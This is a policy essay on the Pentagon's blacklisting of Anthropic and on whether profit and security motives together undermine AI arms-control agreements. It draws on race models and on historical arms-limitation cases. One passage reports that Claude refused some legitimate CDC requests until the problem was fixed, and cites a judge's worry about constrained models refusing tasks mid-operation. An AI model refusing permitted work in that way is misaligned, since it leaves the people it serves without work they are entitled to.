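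The majority also gave the Pentagon more deference than Lin had, because the case involved national security assessments. It found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion about the risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail. That concern can hold even if Anthropic cannot switch off a deployed model, because a model can refuse a task as a result of its training. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

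Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the same words, together with the law's history, as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She also warned that, under the majority's definition, a contractor is certain to "manipulate" its product as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

The two courts could disagree partly because they applied different laws. "Adversary" and "subvert" in the older law suggest an enemy, while the 2018 law covers "any person" and uses the vaguer "manipulate." But the different wording can't explain why Lin and the majority drew opposite conclusions about retaliation from the same events.

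#### The petition for rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had denied the company the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) makes the related criticism that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own statements describe a different kind of threat.

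The court had not acted on the petition by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected it to grant a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a prediction, and full courts rarely grant rehearings.

For now, the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and defense contracts, while Lin's ruling lets other agencies use it. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings is also blocked, and his lawyers conceded that no law allowed it. In the San Francisco case, the Justice Department said the designation at issue there would not stop defense contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even from using it under a general license to write software for a military system, according to Wiley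 Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

### Should a supplier be able to rule out a lawful use?

The Pentagon's case begins with accountability. Congress and the courts set the limits on American forces, and voters can remove the president who commands them, but nobody elected Anthropic. If a supplier can forbid uses that the law allows, it makes a decision that belongs to public officials, and it may reverse that decision when its executives or investors change their minds. Anthropic's limits are also less clear than they sound. Officers would have to judge in the middle of an operation whether a task counts as "mass" surveillance or "autonomous" warfare, and the company might interpret those words differently.

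The military's dependence on Claude makes this worse, because contractors had built it into other products that the military used. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a "mission-critical" supplier that takes the business and keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer also filed the only outside brief supporting the government that the appeals court accepted, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

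Anthropic argues that it never had a veto over military operations. It ruled out two kinds of use in advance, in a contract the Pentagon signed, and by its account it had never objected to a particular operation. A manufacturer that knows its product fails at some use is entitled to say so and to refuse to sell it for that use. A customer that wants something else can buy it elsewhere, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch. The company also argued that the law is a poor guide to what is safe when technology changes faster than the law does. In its petition for rehearing, it warned that American companies could now face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

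The contract's wording mattered because the government and its critics disagree about what the law forbids. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) adds that mass surveillance is already unlawful and that autonomous weapons, under current conditions, probably violate international law. If so, an "any lawful use" term arguably excluded both uses already. But the government can legally buy Americans' data from brokers. Under the Pentagon's wording, its own lawyers would be the first to decide what was lawful, while Anthropic's wording would let the company at least claim a breach of contract.

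The Pentagon's argument is a strong reason to stop buying from Anthropic but a much weaker one to declare the company a security risk, since ending the contract would also have ended any veto. The legal blog Notice & Comment observed that the Pentagon used a rarely used law instead of ordinary procurement channels. The Pentagon replied in court that ordinary channels would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor, hidden inside another company's product. That is a fair concern, given how widely contractors used Claude, but Michael's memo doesn't mention it. Lin also pointed to rules that already restrict subcontracting with excluded companies.

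### How quickly did rivals replace Claude?

The Pentagon found a willing replacement in less than a day, but the switch took more than six months. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. The Pentagon had missed its own 180-day deadline, which passed at the start of September. Work on Maven, Palantir's battlefield software, had moved to other models months earlier.

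Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. He was not a neutral judge, since he had led the negotiations and written the risk memo, and no independent comparison of the models on military tasks is public. He also said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it. With several suppliers in place, the next company to refuse to let its model be used for something will have less bargaining power than Anthropic did.

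Anthropic's refusal therefore did not keep frontier AI out of the work it objected to. Any limits that now apply come from the law and from the contracts of Anthropic's rivals. The refusal may still have influenced those contracts. OpenAI's agreement addresses both uses that Anthropic had ruled out, and OpenAI strengthened the surveillance terms after the public backlash. Without the dispute, there might have been no backlash or published terms.

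### What did the refusal cost?

The lost contract, worth at most $100 million a year on average, was the smallest part of what Anthropic stood to lose. The company told Lin's court that the full set of measures would eliminate 50 to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients and cut its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars," at least twenty times the contract's yearly value. Most of the threatened loss came from the designation and from Hegseth's attempt to make every military contractor choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

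It is unclear how much business Anthropic lost. Before Lin's injunction in March, one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about the measures. Reuters reports that Anthropic puts the loss in the billions, but no outside estimate supports or contradicts this. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue grew in April and June. Lin gave these reports little weight because her injunction had suspended most of the measures by then.

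Trade associations told Lin that their members feared they could be treated like Anthropic without warning. Losing a defense contract is probably not much of a threat to a developer with a large commercial business. Losing other customers because the government has frightened them away is far more serious, and that threat lets the state use a company's profit motive to get what it wants for security. Anthropic had unusually strong reasons to accept the risk of refusing, since its founders had built the company around AI safety and its reputation depended on keeping its word. A supplier with less at stake in the principle would be more likely to give in.

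### Does the case say anything about agreements between states?

The dispute offers little direct evidence about international restraint. No foreign government was involved, and Anthropic's limits applied to two uses of Claude, not to the training of new models. Rivals could take over the work because nothing bound them to the same limits. A law or treaty that bound every American developer would have prevented this, and the Pentagon would have had to persuade lawmakers or other governments to change it instead of turning to another supplier.

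The case also can't show how the US government would treat a limit it had negotiated itself. Hegseth publicly objected to "unelected tech executives" setting the rules. A government could reject a rule from a supplier and still accept the same rule from another state in exchange for something it wanted. In November, less than nine months after ordering agencies to drop Claude, Trump agreed with Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That promise resembles one of the two limits Anthropic had refused to give up.

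## Why might the two motives together be harder to restrain than either alone?

A fine can deter a company that wants profit, and inspections can reassure a state that fears a rival. Both remedies may fail when the same AI model serves the company and the state, because the company can pay for a model that the state would not have funded, and the state can decline to punish the company for building it. The combination may also change the politics, since companies help officials judge how serious the foreign threat is, and people who want profits may support the same policies as people who want security.

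### The company pays for what the state wants

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Because neither race is meaningfully regulated, Ferguson sees only financial and physical constraints on them. Combining the two motives loosens the financial constraint, because companies that expect to sell their models pay for the chips and data centers.

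According to Chatham House, big American cloud companies invested more than $300 billion in data centers, computing and other infrastructure in 2025, equal to nearly a third of the Pentagon's annual budget. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with frontier developers were far smaller.

The security motive may help the companies in return. Investors have become more skeptical that frontier AI will earn back what it costs, but Chatham House thinks that treating the race as a security matter may keep spending high for longer. One possible reason is that investors expect a government to support companies it considers essential.

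The profit motive helps a state more when the state openly stays out of an agreement, or interprets the cap loosely, than when it hides a training run. A company recovers the cost of a model by selling it, and it would struggle to sell one far above an agreed cap without revealing the breach. It could keep the model for its own research, but a sudden improvement in its other products might also reveal the breach.

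### The state stops enforcing against its own supplier

A government that uses a company's models can hurt itself by punishing that company for exceeding a treaty limit. A large fine could delay the next model, and an order to stop training could leave the armed forces without a tool they expected.

Abiri describes a related pattern in how governments decide whether to regulate AI. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, for example, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry and that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their militaries and intelligence services. Abiri argues that this way of thinking reduces international coordination to little more than declarations of principle. Abiri attributes its persistence to companies' preference for freedom over accountability and politicians' preference for simple stories, but does not measure these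 motives.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, is an example of light enforcement. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Four of the six signatories (Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, through SpaceX) also have agreements to put their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks.

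The accord is consistent with the idea that governments go easy on their suppliers, but it is weak evidence. A president who disliked regulation in general might have offered the same terms to companies that sold nothing to the military. The accord also doesn't show the government declining to enforce a limit on training, because there was no binding limit to enforce.

### A worked example

A simple calculation, in arbitrary units, shows how these two mechanisms could lead a state to break an agreement it would otherwise keep. Suppose two states have agreed to cap AI training.

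A company would gain 10, after development costs, by breaking the cap. Its government detects a breach with probability 0.5 and fines the company 30. If the government has no security interest in the model, the company complies because the expected fine of 15 exceeds the gain.

A state with no company to build the model would gain a military advantage worth 8 by breaching, but would spend 6 building the model. The other state detects a breach with probability 0.5, and its retaliation inflicts a loss of 10. The state without a company also does better by complying.

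When the two motives combine, the company builds the model and pays the 6, and its gain of 10 is already net of that amount. The state gets the advantage of 8 and risks only the retaliation, so it waives the fine. Both now defect, even though the model is worth no more to either than before.

| Case | Company's payoff from a breach | State's payoff from a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 10 − (0.5 × 30) = −5 | No security gain | Company complies |
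| Security alone | No company involved | 8 − 6 − (0.5 × 10) = −3 | State complies |
| Combined | 10, with no fine | 8 − (0.5 × 10) = 3 | Both defect |
| Combined, with foreign detection at 0.9 | 10 − (0.5 × 30) = −5 | 8 − (0.9 × 10) = −1 | State enforces again, so the company complies |
| Combined, with 24 in foreign sales at risk | 10 − (0.5 × 24) = −2 | 3, if the company went ahead | Company complies |

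The result requires both mechanisms. If the company paid for the model but the state still imposed the fine, the company would lose 5. If the state had to pay the 6 itself, it would lose 3 and would have no reason to waive the fine.

The combination also makes verification harder. A foreign detection probability above 0.2 is enough for deterrence when the state pays for the model, but it has to be above 0.8 when the company pays. An inspection system good enough for a government weapons program could therefore be too weak for a commercial industry that the government also relies on.

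Putting the company's foreign sales at risk restores compliance in the table, but a subsidy could undo it. The company loses 2 by going ahead and the state gains 3, so the state could pay the company 2.5, perhaps through a defense contract, and leave both slightly better off. The threatened loss of sales would have to exceed 26, instead of 24, to rule out such a deal.

The numbers in this example were chosen to produce this result, and different numbers could change it. If the military advantage were worth only 4, the state would enforce the cap even if the company paid. If it were worth 12, the state would break the cap at its own expense. Combining the two motives changes the outcome only when the advantage is worth between 5 and 11, and nobody knows where frontier AI falls on such a scale.

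### The company helps assess the threat

The state's estimate of its military advantage may come from a source with an interest in the answer. Securitization theory, from international relations, examines how an issue comes to be treated as a security matter. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) explains that someone with influence presents the issue as a threat to the survival of something the audience values, such as the nation. If the audience accepts this, exceptional measures seem justified. The theory is about whether the claim persuades people, not whether it is true. An AI company could make such a claim about China, and the exceptional measure could be to leave its own product unrestricted.

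Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells labeled passages by theme in 25 American texts on AI from government bodies, technical organizations and the news media, then counted how often the themes appeared together. In these texts, talk of adversaries appeared with military responses much more often than with rules. "Adversary" overlapped with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once, while "regulation" overlapped with "risk" 66 times. The sample is small, and the counts can't show that the language caused any policy. The technical organizations also tended to present AI as a danger to all of humanity, which favors international coordination.

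Companies can influence official assessments through the briefings and forecasts their Pentagon contracts require. Former executives also advise the government. Eric Schmidt, once Google's chief executive, chaired a national commission that warned in 2021 that China would probably take the lead in AI within a decade unless the United States acted. The Responsible Statecraft opinion article *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* cites this warning and accuses the industry of exploiting fears of China to block safety rules.

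Schmidt's warning could be right despite his background, and the American lead did narrow afterward. But this mechanism can work without a company lying, because its staff may sincerely overestimate how much their technology matters. In the worked example, a briefing that raised the state's estimate of the advantage from 8 to 12 would make the state willing to break the cap even if it had to pay for the model.

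### How race framing raises "enmity"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how much can depend on what a competitor expects to lose if someone else wins. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

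A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does win. These effects balance when safety equals µ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams and µ is the highest capability a team could have. The probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least as large as *en*. With two teams and µ = 0.5, the results are:

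- Enmity of 0.25 leads both teams to choose full safety, so there is no risk of disaster.
- Enmity of 0.5 gives a 50% chance of disaster.
- Enmity of 1 gives a 75% chance.

Companies that compete only for customers probably have fairly low enmity. The loser gives up revenue, but its owners and staff still benefit from useful AI. Describing the competition as a race with China makes losing seem worse, because a Chinese victory is presented as the end of American security or of democracy. If executives and officials believe this, enmity (*e*) moves toward 1, and risks that would be foolish in a commercial contest begin to look reasonable.

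This extends the model beyond its original purpose. Armstrong and colleagues treat each team as a single actor with the same enmity toward all the others, whereas an American company might see a California rival very differently from a Chinese one. They also study cuts to safety, not broken treaties. But a state that dreads its rival's success also has more reason to break a cap. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes this incentive with a "rivalry coefficient," which measures how much one country's security falls when its rival's capability rises. If one country pauses while its rival continues and gains 10 units of capability, the country that paused loses 2 units of security with a coefficient of 0.2 and 10 with a coefficient of 1.

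Inspections could make a race more dangerous by revealing competitors' capabilities. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with two teams, µ = 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if every team knows every other team's capability, because close competitors cut safety to stay ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that states reduce safety drastically when they learn they are close, but compete less when they learn they are far apart. Overall, the researchers found less risk in races between states when capabilities were public than when they were private. Inspections under a cap would also stop some violations, which Armstrong and colleagues' model does not include.

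### Patriotic and commercial supporters form one coalition

People can support the same policy for different reasons. In his 1983 essay *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle, an economist then at the Federal Trade Commission, used the example of American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down legal competitors. Yandle thought such alliances explained many costly regulations and made them hard to reform.

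Export controls on AI chips appeal both to officials who fear China's military and to developers with Chinese competitors. A similar coalition could oppose a training cap, using security as its public justification and drawing on the companies' money and technical expertise. But safety campaigners could also form a coalition for restraint with established developers that expect new rules to burden their rivals more.

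A coalition at home can limit what a government can promise abroad. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) compares international negotiation to a game on two boards, where a leader bargains with foreign governments on one and domestic groups on the other. The leader's "win-set" is every agreement that would get enough support at home. Two countries can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

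Putnam's definition of ratification includes more than a legislative vote. If a government agrees to an austerity program with the International Monetary Fund but labor unions refuse to cooperate, he counts that as a failure to ratify. AI companies could have similar power over a training cap, since inspectors would need access to their data centers and records.

The combined motive could shrink the win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home, by ruling out compromises. If commercial and military AI were separate, negotiators might gain companies' support for a cap by exempting commercial models, or the armed forces' support by exempting military ones. When the same model serves both purposes, either exemption would leave little for the cap to restrict.

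Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a leader chooses to break a promise, from involuntary defection, in which domestic opposition prevents the leader from keeping it. Other countries may struggle to tell them apart, particularly since a leader who wants to cheat can blame opponents at home. A government that failed to enforce a cap against its defense suppliers could use this excuse.

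In the worked example, domestic politics could undo the benefit of better foreign detection. With detection at 0.9, the state loses 1 by tolerating a breach. If the president would lose political support worth 2 by fining a popular company, the state would tolerate the breach anyway.

However, domestic interests can also make an agreement possible. Putnam's main case is a 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where Germany, Japan and the United States each accepted policies that a powerful minority within its own government already favored. Foreign pressure helped these minorities prevail at home. AI companies that want a common limit might play the same role.

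### Do recent models include both companies and states?

Recent research mostly studies the two races separately. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe if they race, and 69 months with about a 4% chance if they follow a common rule on how much computing power each devotes to research. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, so they are assumptions, not forecasts.

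The companies in this model race because each wants commercial leadership and bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. The contest for leadership accounts for 65% of the difference in risk, averaged over two ways of separating these causes, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. Commercial competition can therefore produce a dangerous race even without a foreign rival, which is a reason not to attribute every failure of restraint to the combination of profit and security motives.

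In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two countries that agree to pause and can monitor each other at a cost. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, a country that cheats needs less and less time to catch up with the frontier. At the start, the leading country has 12 months to respond if the other cheats, but after two years it has less than six. A high chance of detection is therefore not enough if detection comes too late. In the main example, the agreement holds for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost prevents any agreement.

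This model treats each country as a single player, so it leaves out companies that could fund a secret advance or escape a fine. Including companies could make agreement harder. Gan counts lower development costs among a country's gains from a pause. If companies bear those costs, the government saves less by pausing and has less reason to pay for monitoring.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. With enough competitors, they race even when each expects success to do more harm than good. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. In the model, a public project that puts safety first can lead private companies to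 be more cautious. But a government acting on the security motive might instead fund a project that puts speed first.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) considers a voluntary regulator that would help competing developers cooperate, and acknowledges that American or Chinese national programs could bypass it. The paper considers this less serious than it seems, because export controls and political hostility already keep those programs from cooperating. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) comes closer to connecting competition between companies with rivalry between nations. It links a country's AI power to its total computing capability, which two rival nations each try to increase through domestic measures. But the model is qualitative, so it can't be used to estimate how much a company's profits would add to the risk of defection.

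### Why the combination might help restraint

A state that depends on a few suppliers may be able to control them, because it has fewer companies to watch and can threaten to cancel their contracts or exclude them from other business. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how much pressure the US government can apply. Government customers can also ask for safer products, although CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cautions that companies' different ways of making money could increase or reduce demand for safety and security.

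Having fewer competitors also reduces the danger in several models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with µ = 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 75% with four teams and 50% with two. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that consolidation improves welfare in some circumstances.

More control over its suppliers helps a government keep its promises, which makes control a good answer to involuntary defection. But it does little if the government itself wants the breach. In the worked example, the government would still waive the fine even if it detected every violation by its own company. The Pentagon also took more than six months to replace Claude, so a threat to shut down an important supplier immediately may not be believable.

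Cleared companies, whose staff can see classified information, could make verification cheaper. Their engineers know what a large training run needs and how someone might disguise one, so they could help intelligence agencies interpret evidence about foreign data centers, or design inspections that protect trade secrets. In Gan's second model, a pause could last about a year longer if their help halved the cost of monitoring. But a company that wants the pause to end has a reason to exaggerate signs of foreign cheating, and China would be unlikely to accept inspectors who worked for American developers. Cleared companies are therefore more useful as technical advisers than as judges of whether China has complied.

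Competition among companies could also make violations more likely to be detected at home. A developer that obeys a cap loses customers to one that secretly breaks it, so it has a commercial reason to report suspicious behavior. If it took its evidence to the press or the legislature, the government would find it more embarrassing to waive the fine.

Self-interest may lead companies and states to accept limits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximizing companies that face a shared risk of a disaster that would end both their profits. If neither is ahead, both can choose to pause as long as their technology is not too far beyond what is known to be safe. Past that point, they race. The paper suggests that these results might also apply to the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could also drive countries toward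 a moratorium on superintelligence. If the shared danger is large enough and both sides recognize it, the profit and security motives could each favor restraint, and together they would strengthen an agreement.

### What would one observe?

A state might oppose a limit for security reasons alone, and a company for profit alone, so opposition by itself is not enough to identify any of the four mechanisms. The table lists more specific signs.

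| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays for what the state wants | The state loses interest in exceeding a limit when private investment dries up | The state funds the same work itself |
| The state stops enforcing against its supplier | Defense suppliers receive lighter penalties than similar companies for the same violation | Suppliers and other companies receive the same penalties |
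| The company helps assess the threat | Official estimates of China's progress follow company briefings, even when other intelligence disagrees | Analysts without access to company briefings reach the same estimates |
| Patriotic and commercial supporters form one coalition | Security officials and companies coordinate against a limit that neither could defeat alone | One group drops its opposition when it gets an exemption, and the limit then passes |

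Outsiders would have trouble seeing some of these signs because intelligence estimates and many defense contracts are secret. Penalties would be easier to compare if regulators published them. Researchers could also compare limits on technologies that only governments buy with limits on technologies that companies sell widely. If states broke both kinds of limit equally often, and the technologies had similar military value and equally good inspections, the profit motive would probably add little to the difficulty of restraint.

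## What do earlier arms agreements show about companies with a stake in them?

In two of the four cases below, people with a commercial interest campaigned against an arms limit. In the third, an industry campaigned for one. In the fourth, a state secretly broke a treaty even though no private company stood to profit from the breach.

### The shipbuilders' man in Geneva, 1927

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleship and aircraft carrier fleets of five naval powers, but not the number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines they could build. In 1927 President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four to Geneva to extend the limits to those ships. France and Italy declined. The United States, Britain and Japan talked from June 20 to August 4 and failed to agree.

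The main dispute was over cruisers. Britain wanted many of them to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted parity with Britain at a lower total tonnage. American shipbuilders wanted orders, which a low tonnage limit would reduce.

Three shipbuilding companies paid William B. Shearer, who campaigned for a bigger navy, to attend the Geneva naval talks as an "observer." TIME's *Army & Navy* reports that he spent six weeks there spreading statistics meant to keep the British and Americans from agreeing, and took credit when the talks collapsed. Viscount Bridgeman, Britain's navy minister at the time, later accused him of "gross misrepresentation" of British aims. According to the news report *Against Britain*, Bridgeman recalled that his statement accepting American parity had been deliberately distorted.

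The arrangement became a scandal in 1929 because Shearer sued the companies for $257,655 in back pay. He said he had spent sums "well up in six figures" to break up the conference, TIME's *National Affairs* reported. The Senate Naval Affairs Committee's *Alleged activities at Geneva Conference* (1930) records the hearings a Senate subcommittee held from September 1929 to January 1930. One shipbuilding executive testified that the three companies had paid Shearer about $46,750 in all, according to the Australian Press Association's *Big Navies*. The association's *Big Navy Propaganda* reported that Charles Schwab, chairman of Bethlehem Steel, called hiring Shearer "most unwise" and said he had learned of it only months later.

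Before the senators, Shearer no longer claimed to have broken up the conference. The Australian Press Association's *Naval Propagandist* reports that he also said no American delegate had wanted it to fail. Neither version is reliable, because he had reason to exaggerate his influence when he was suing for payment and to play it down when he was under investigation.

Historical accounts blame the conference's failure mainly on causes other than Shearer. *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference* gives the immediate cause as the Americans' failure to win concessions on cruisers from Britain. *Inside the Geneva Naval Arms Control Conference* (Cambridge University Press, 2014) puts more of the blame on politics in London. Coolidge had confidentially offered a compromise based on the fighting power of the two fleets, which would have allowed Britain more small cruisers. Admiral David Beatty,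 the Royal Navy's professional head, secretly rejected it, and Winston Churchill, then in charge of Britain's finances, backed the navy's demand for superiority. On either account, the conference could have failed without Shearer.

The next conference supports this view. The Spectator (1929) wrote in September that the cruiser dispute was essentially the same as at Geneva. But in 1930 the three countries agreed in London to limit cruisers, although the shipbuilders still wanted orders. Governments had concluded from Geneva that naval experts should advise at such talks instead of leading them. The scandal may also have weakened the shipbuilders, so the comparison doesn't prove that their lobbying was harmless.

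Shearer may have had more influence in Washington. He handed out pamphlets in the Capitol when the House passed a bill for 15 new cruisers in 1928. According to the United Press Association's *American Shipbuilders*, he wrote to the president of the Newport News shipyard the following March that a secret British document he had obtained had influenced the bill's course in the Senate. This was another boast to a client. Senator William Borah suspected that Shearer belonged to a much larger network of propagandists, but the committee limited its inquiry to Geneva.

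The government may also have tried to restrain the companies, using its power over a supplier to protect its diplomacy. Shearer testified that his contract ended after Secretary of State Frank Kellogg told Bethlehem to drop him or face a revived $15 million government lawsuit, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Naval Armaments* (1929), but he had the story secondhand.

### Chemists and soldiers against the Geneva Protocol

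The Geneva Protocol of June 1925 bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. It does not ban making or storing them, and it provides for no inspections or penalties. The United States helped draft it and signed it.

When Coolidge sent the protocol to the Senate in January 1926, approval looked easy. In 1922 the Senate had voted 72–0 for another treaty with a similar ban on gas, though that treaty never took effect because France did not ratify it.

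By then the opponents had organized. The Chemical Warfare Service, the Army branch that developed gas weapons and defenses against them, was trying to justify its existence in peacetime. It had allies in the American Chemical Society. At least 500 of the society's members had served in the Chemical Warfare Service during the First World War. The society lobbied every senator, and at its August 1926 meeting members passed resolutions calling the ban a menace to humanity and to American safety. About a dozen veterans' organizations sent petitions.

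The campaigners argued that armies would always use an effective weapon, so the country had to be ready for gas warfare. They also called gas more humane than explosives. Supporters of this view cited British army figures, later disputed, that only 3% of gas casualties had died.

Commercial interests also opposed the protocol. Senator Joseph Ransdell of Louisiana spoke up for industrial chemistry and hoped the Senate would shelve the protocol for good. After a short debate in December 1926, the administration withdrew it without a vote because it saw no chance of winning the necessary two-thirds majority. NTI, a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction, attributes the protocol's failure to strong lobbying by the Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry.

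The case fits the idea of a coalition in which some members want security and others want business. But the motives are hard to separate, because the Service's officers were defending their own jobs as well as the country, and many chemists were proud of their war work. The Service's budget was small, averaging about $1.2 million a year from the late 1920s to the early 1930s, so hope of continued government support for chemistry may have mattered more than sales of gas.

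The administration also made the campaign's work easier. The 1922 treaty came to a vote seven weeks after it was signed, but the protocol was not debated until 18 months after its signing. Officials did not secure the support of the War and Navy Departments, although both leaned in favor of the protocol, and Coolidge left it out of his annual message to Congress that December. General John Pershing, who had commanded American forces in Europe, wanted gas abolished, so the Service did not speak for the whole military.

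Opponents also had a reasonable objection to the text. Kellogg admitted that the United States would have to rely on the "good faith of nations." A senator with no stake in the chemical industry could have doubted that nations would keep such a promise in a war.

Staying out of the protocol did not lead the United States to use gas. During the Second World War, President Franklin Roosevelt promised that the country would use gas only if its enemies used it first, which is close to what the protocol required. The American Chemical Society reversed its position in 1970, after President Richard Nixon asked the Senate to reconsider. The Senate consented in December 1974, and President Gerald Ford completed ratification the next month.

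### Why the chemical industry changed sides

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, is far stricter than the protocol. It bans making and possessing chemical weapons as well as using them, and it lets international inspectors into commercial plants. Yet the American chemical industry helped write it and campaigned for ratification.

#### Little money and a bad name

Military sales mattered little to the chemical industry as a whole, even when chemical companies were still lobbying for chemical weapons. HuffPost UK's *What Happened to the US Army's Chemical Weapons?* describes how the Army Chemical Corps and an association funded by chemical companies pushed for more research on chemical and biological warfare. Pentagon spending on it rose from $35 million a year in 1959 to $158 million in 1964. Even if chemical companies had received all of the 1964 money, it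 would have equaled only about 0.6% of the $27.7 billion worth of products the industry made in 1960. The industry could therefore change sides without losing much revenue, but it must have had another reason for doing so.

Reputation best explains the timing. During the Vietnam War, the public turned against companies that made napalm and Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed over forests and crops. Winzoski (2011) argues in *Opting Out of the Iron Triangle* that the industry changed its position largely to repair its image after Agent Orange and other scandals.

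*The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives three reasons why the Chemical Manufacturers Association began to support a chemical weapons ban in 1978. Its members no longer made the weapons, they expected public credit for supporting a ban and serious damage from opposing one, and they preferred shaping the treaty to having one imposed on them. The association's support mattered because its members owned more than 90% of American chemical production capacity.

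Two companies acted on this new attitude in 1990. Occidental Chemical and Mobay were the only American producers able to supply enough thionyl chloride, an ingredient in pesticides, plastics and the nerve agent sarin. Both refused to sell it to the Pentagon, citing company bans on sales that contribute to chemical weapons. Production at the Army's plant in Arkansas stopped, and the Pentagon considered using a 40-year-old law to compel them to sell, according to Newsweek's *Defense* (1990). That law was the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in 2026. A Mobay spokesman told TIME that contributing to chemical weapons was unethical. Mobay also had a reputation to protect, because German authorities were investigating its parent, Bayer, over sales to Iran. In May the administration offered to halt production of the weapons.

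#### A say in the inspections

Companies worried most about trade secrets, since an inspector might learn a valuable process from the layout of a plant or the temperature of a reaction. By joining the negotiations, they obtained protections that let a plant cover sensitive equipment and agree in advance on what the inspectors would see.

The convention also sorts chemicals into lists by how useful they are for weapons and for ordinary products, with the tightest controls on those that have almost no civilian use. For widely sold chemicals that could be turned into weapons with more work, companies have to report only if they handle more than 30 tons a year. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing record, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a Commerce Department official estimated that about 2,000 American sites would have to file reports. More than 90% of them would need only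 a three-page form, and inspectors would make routine visits to about 40 commercial sites a year.

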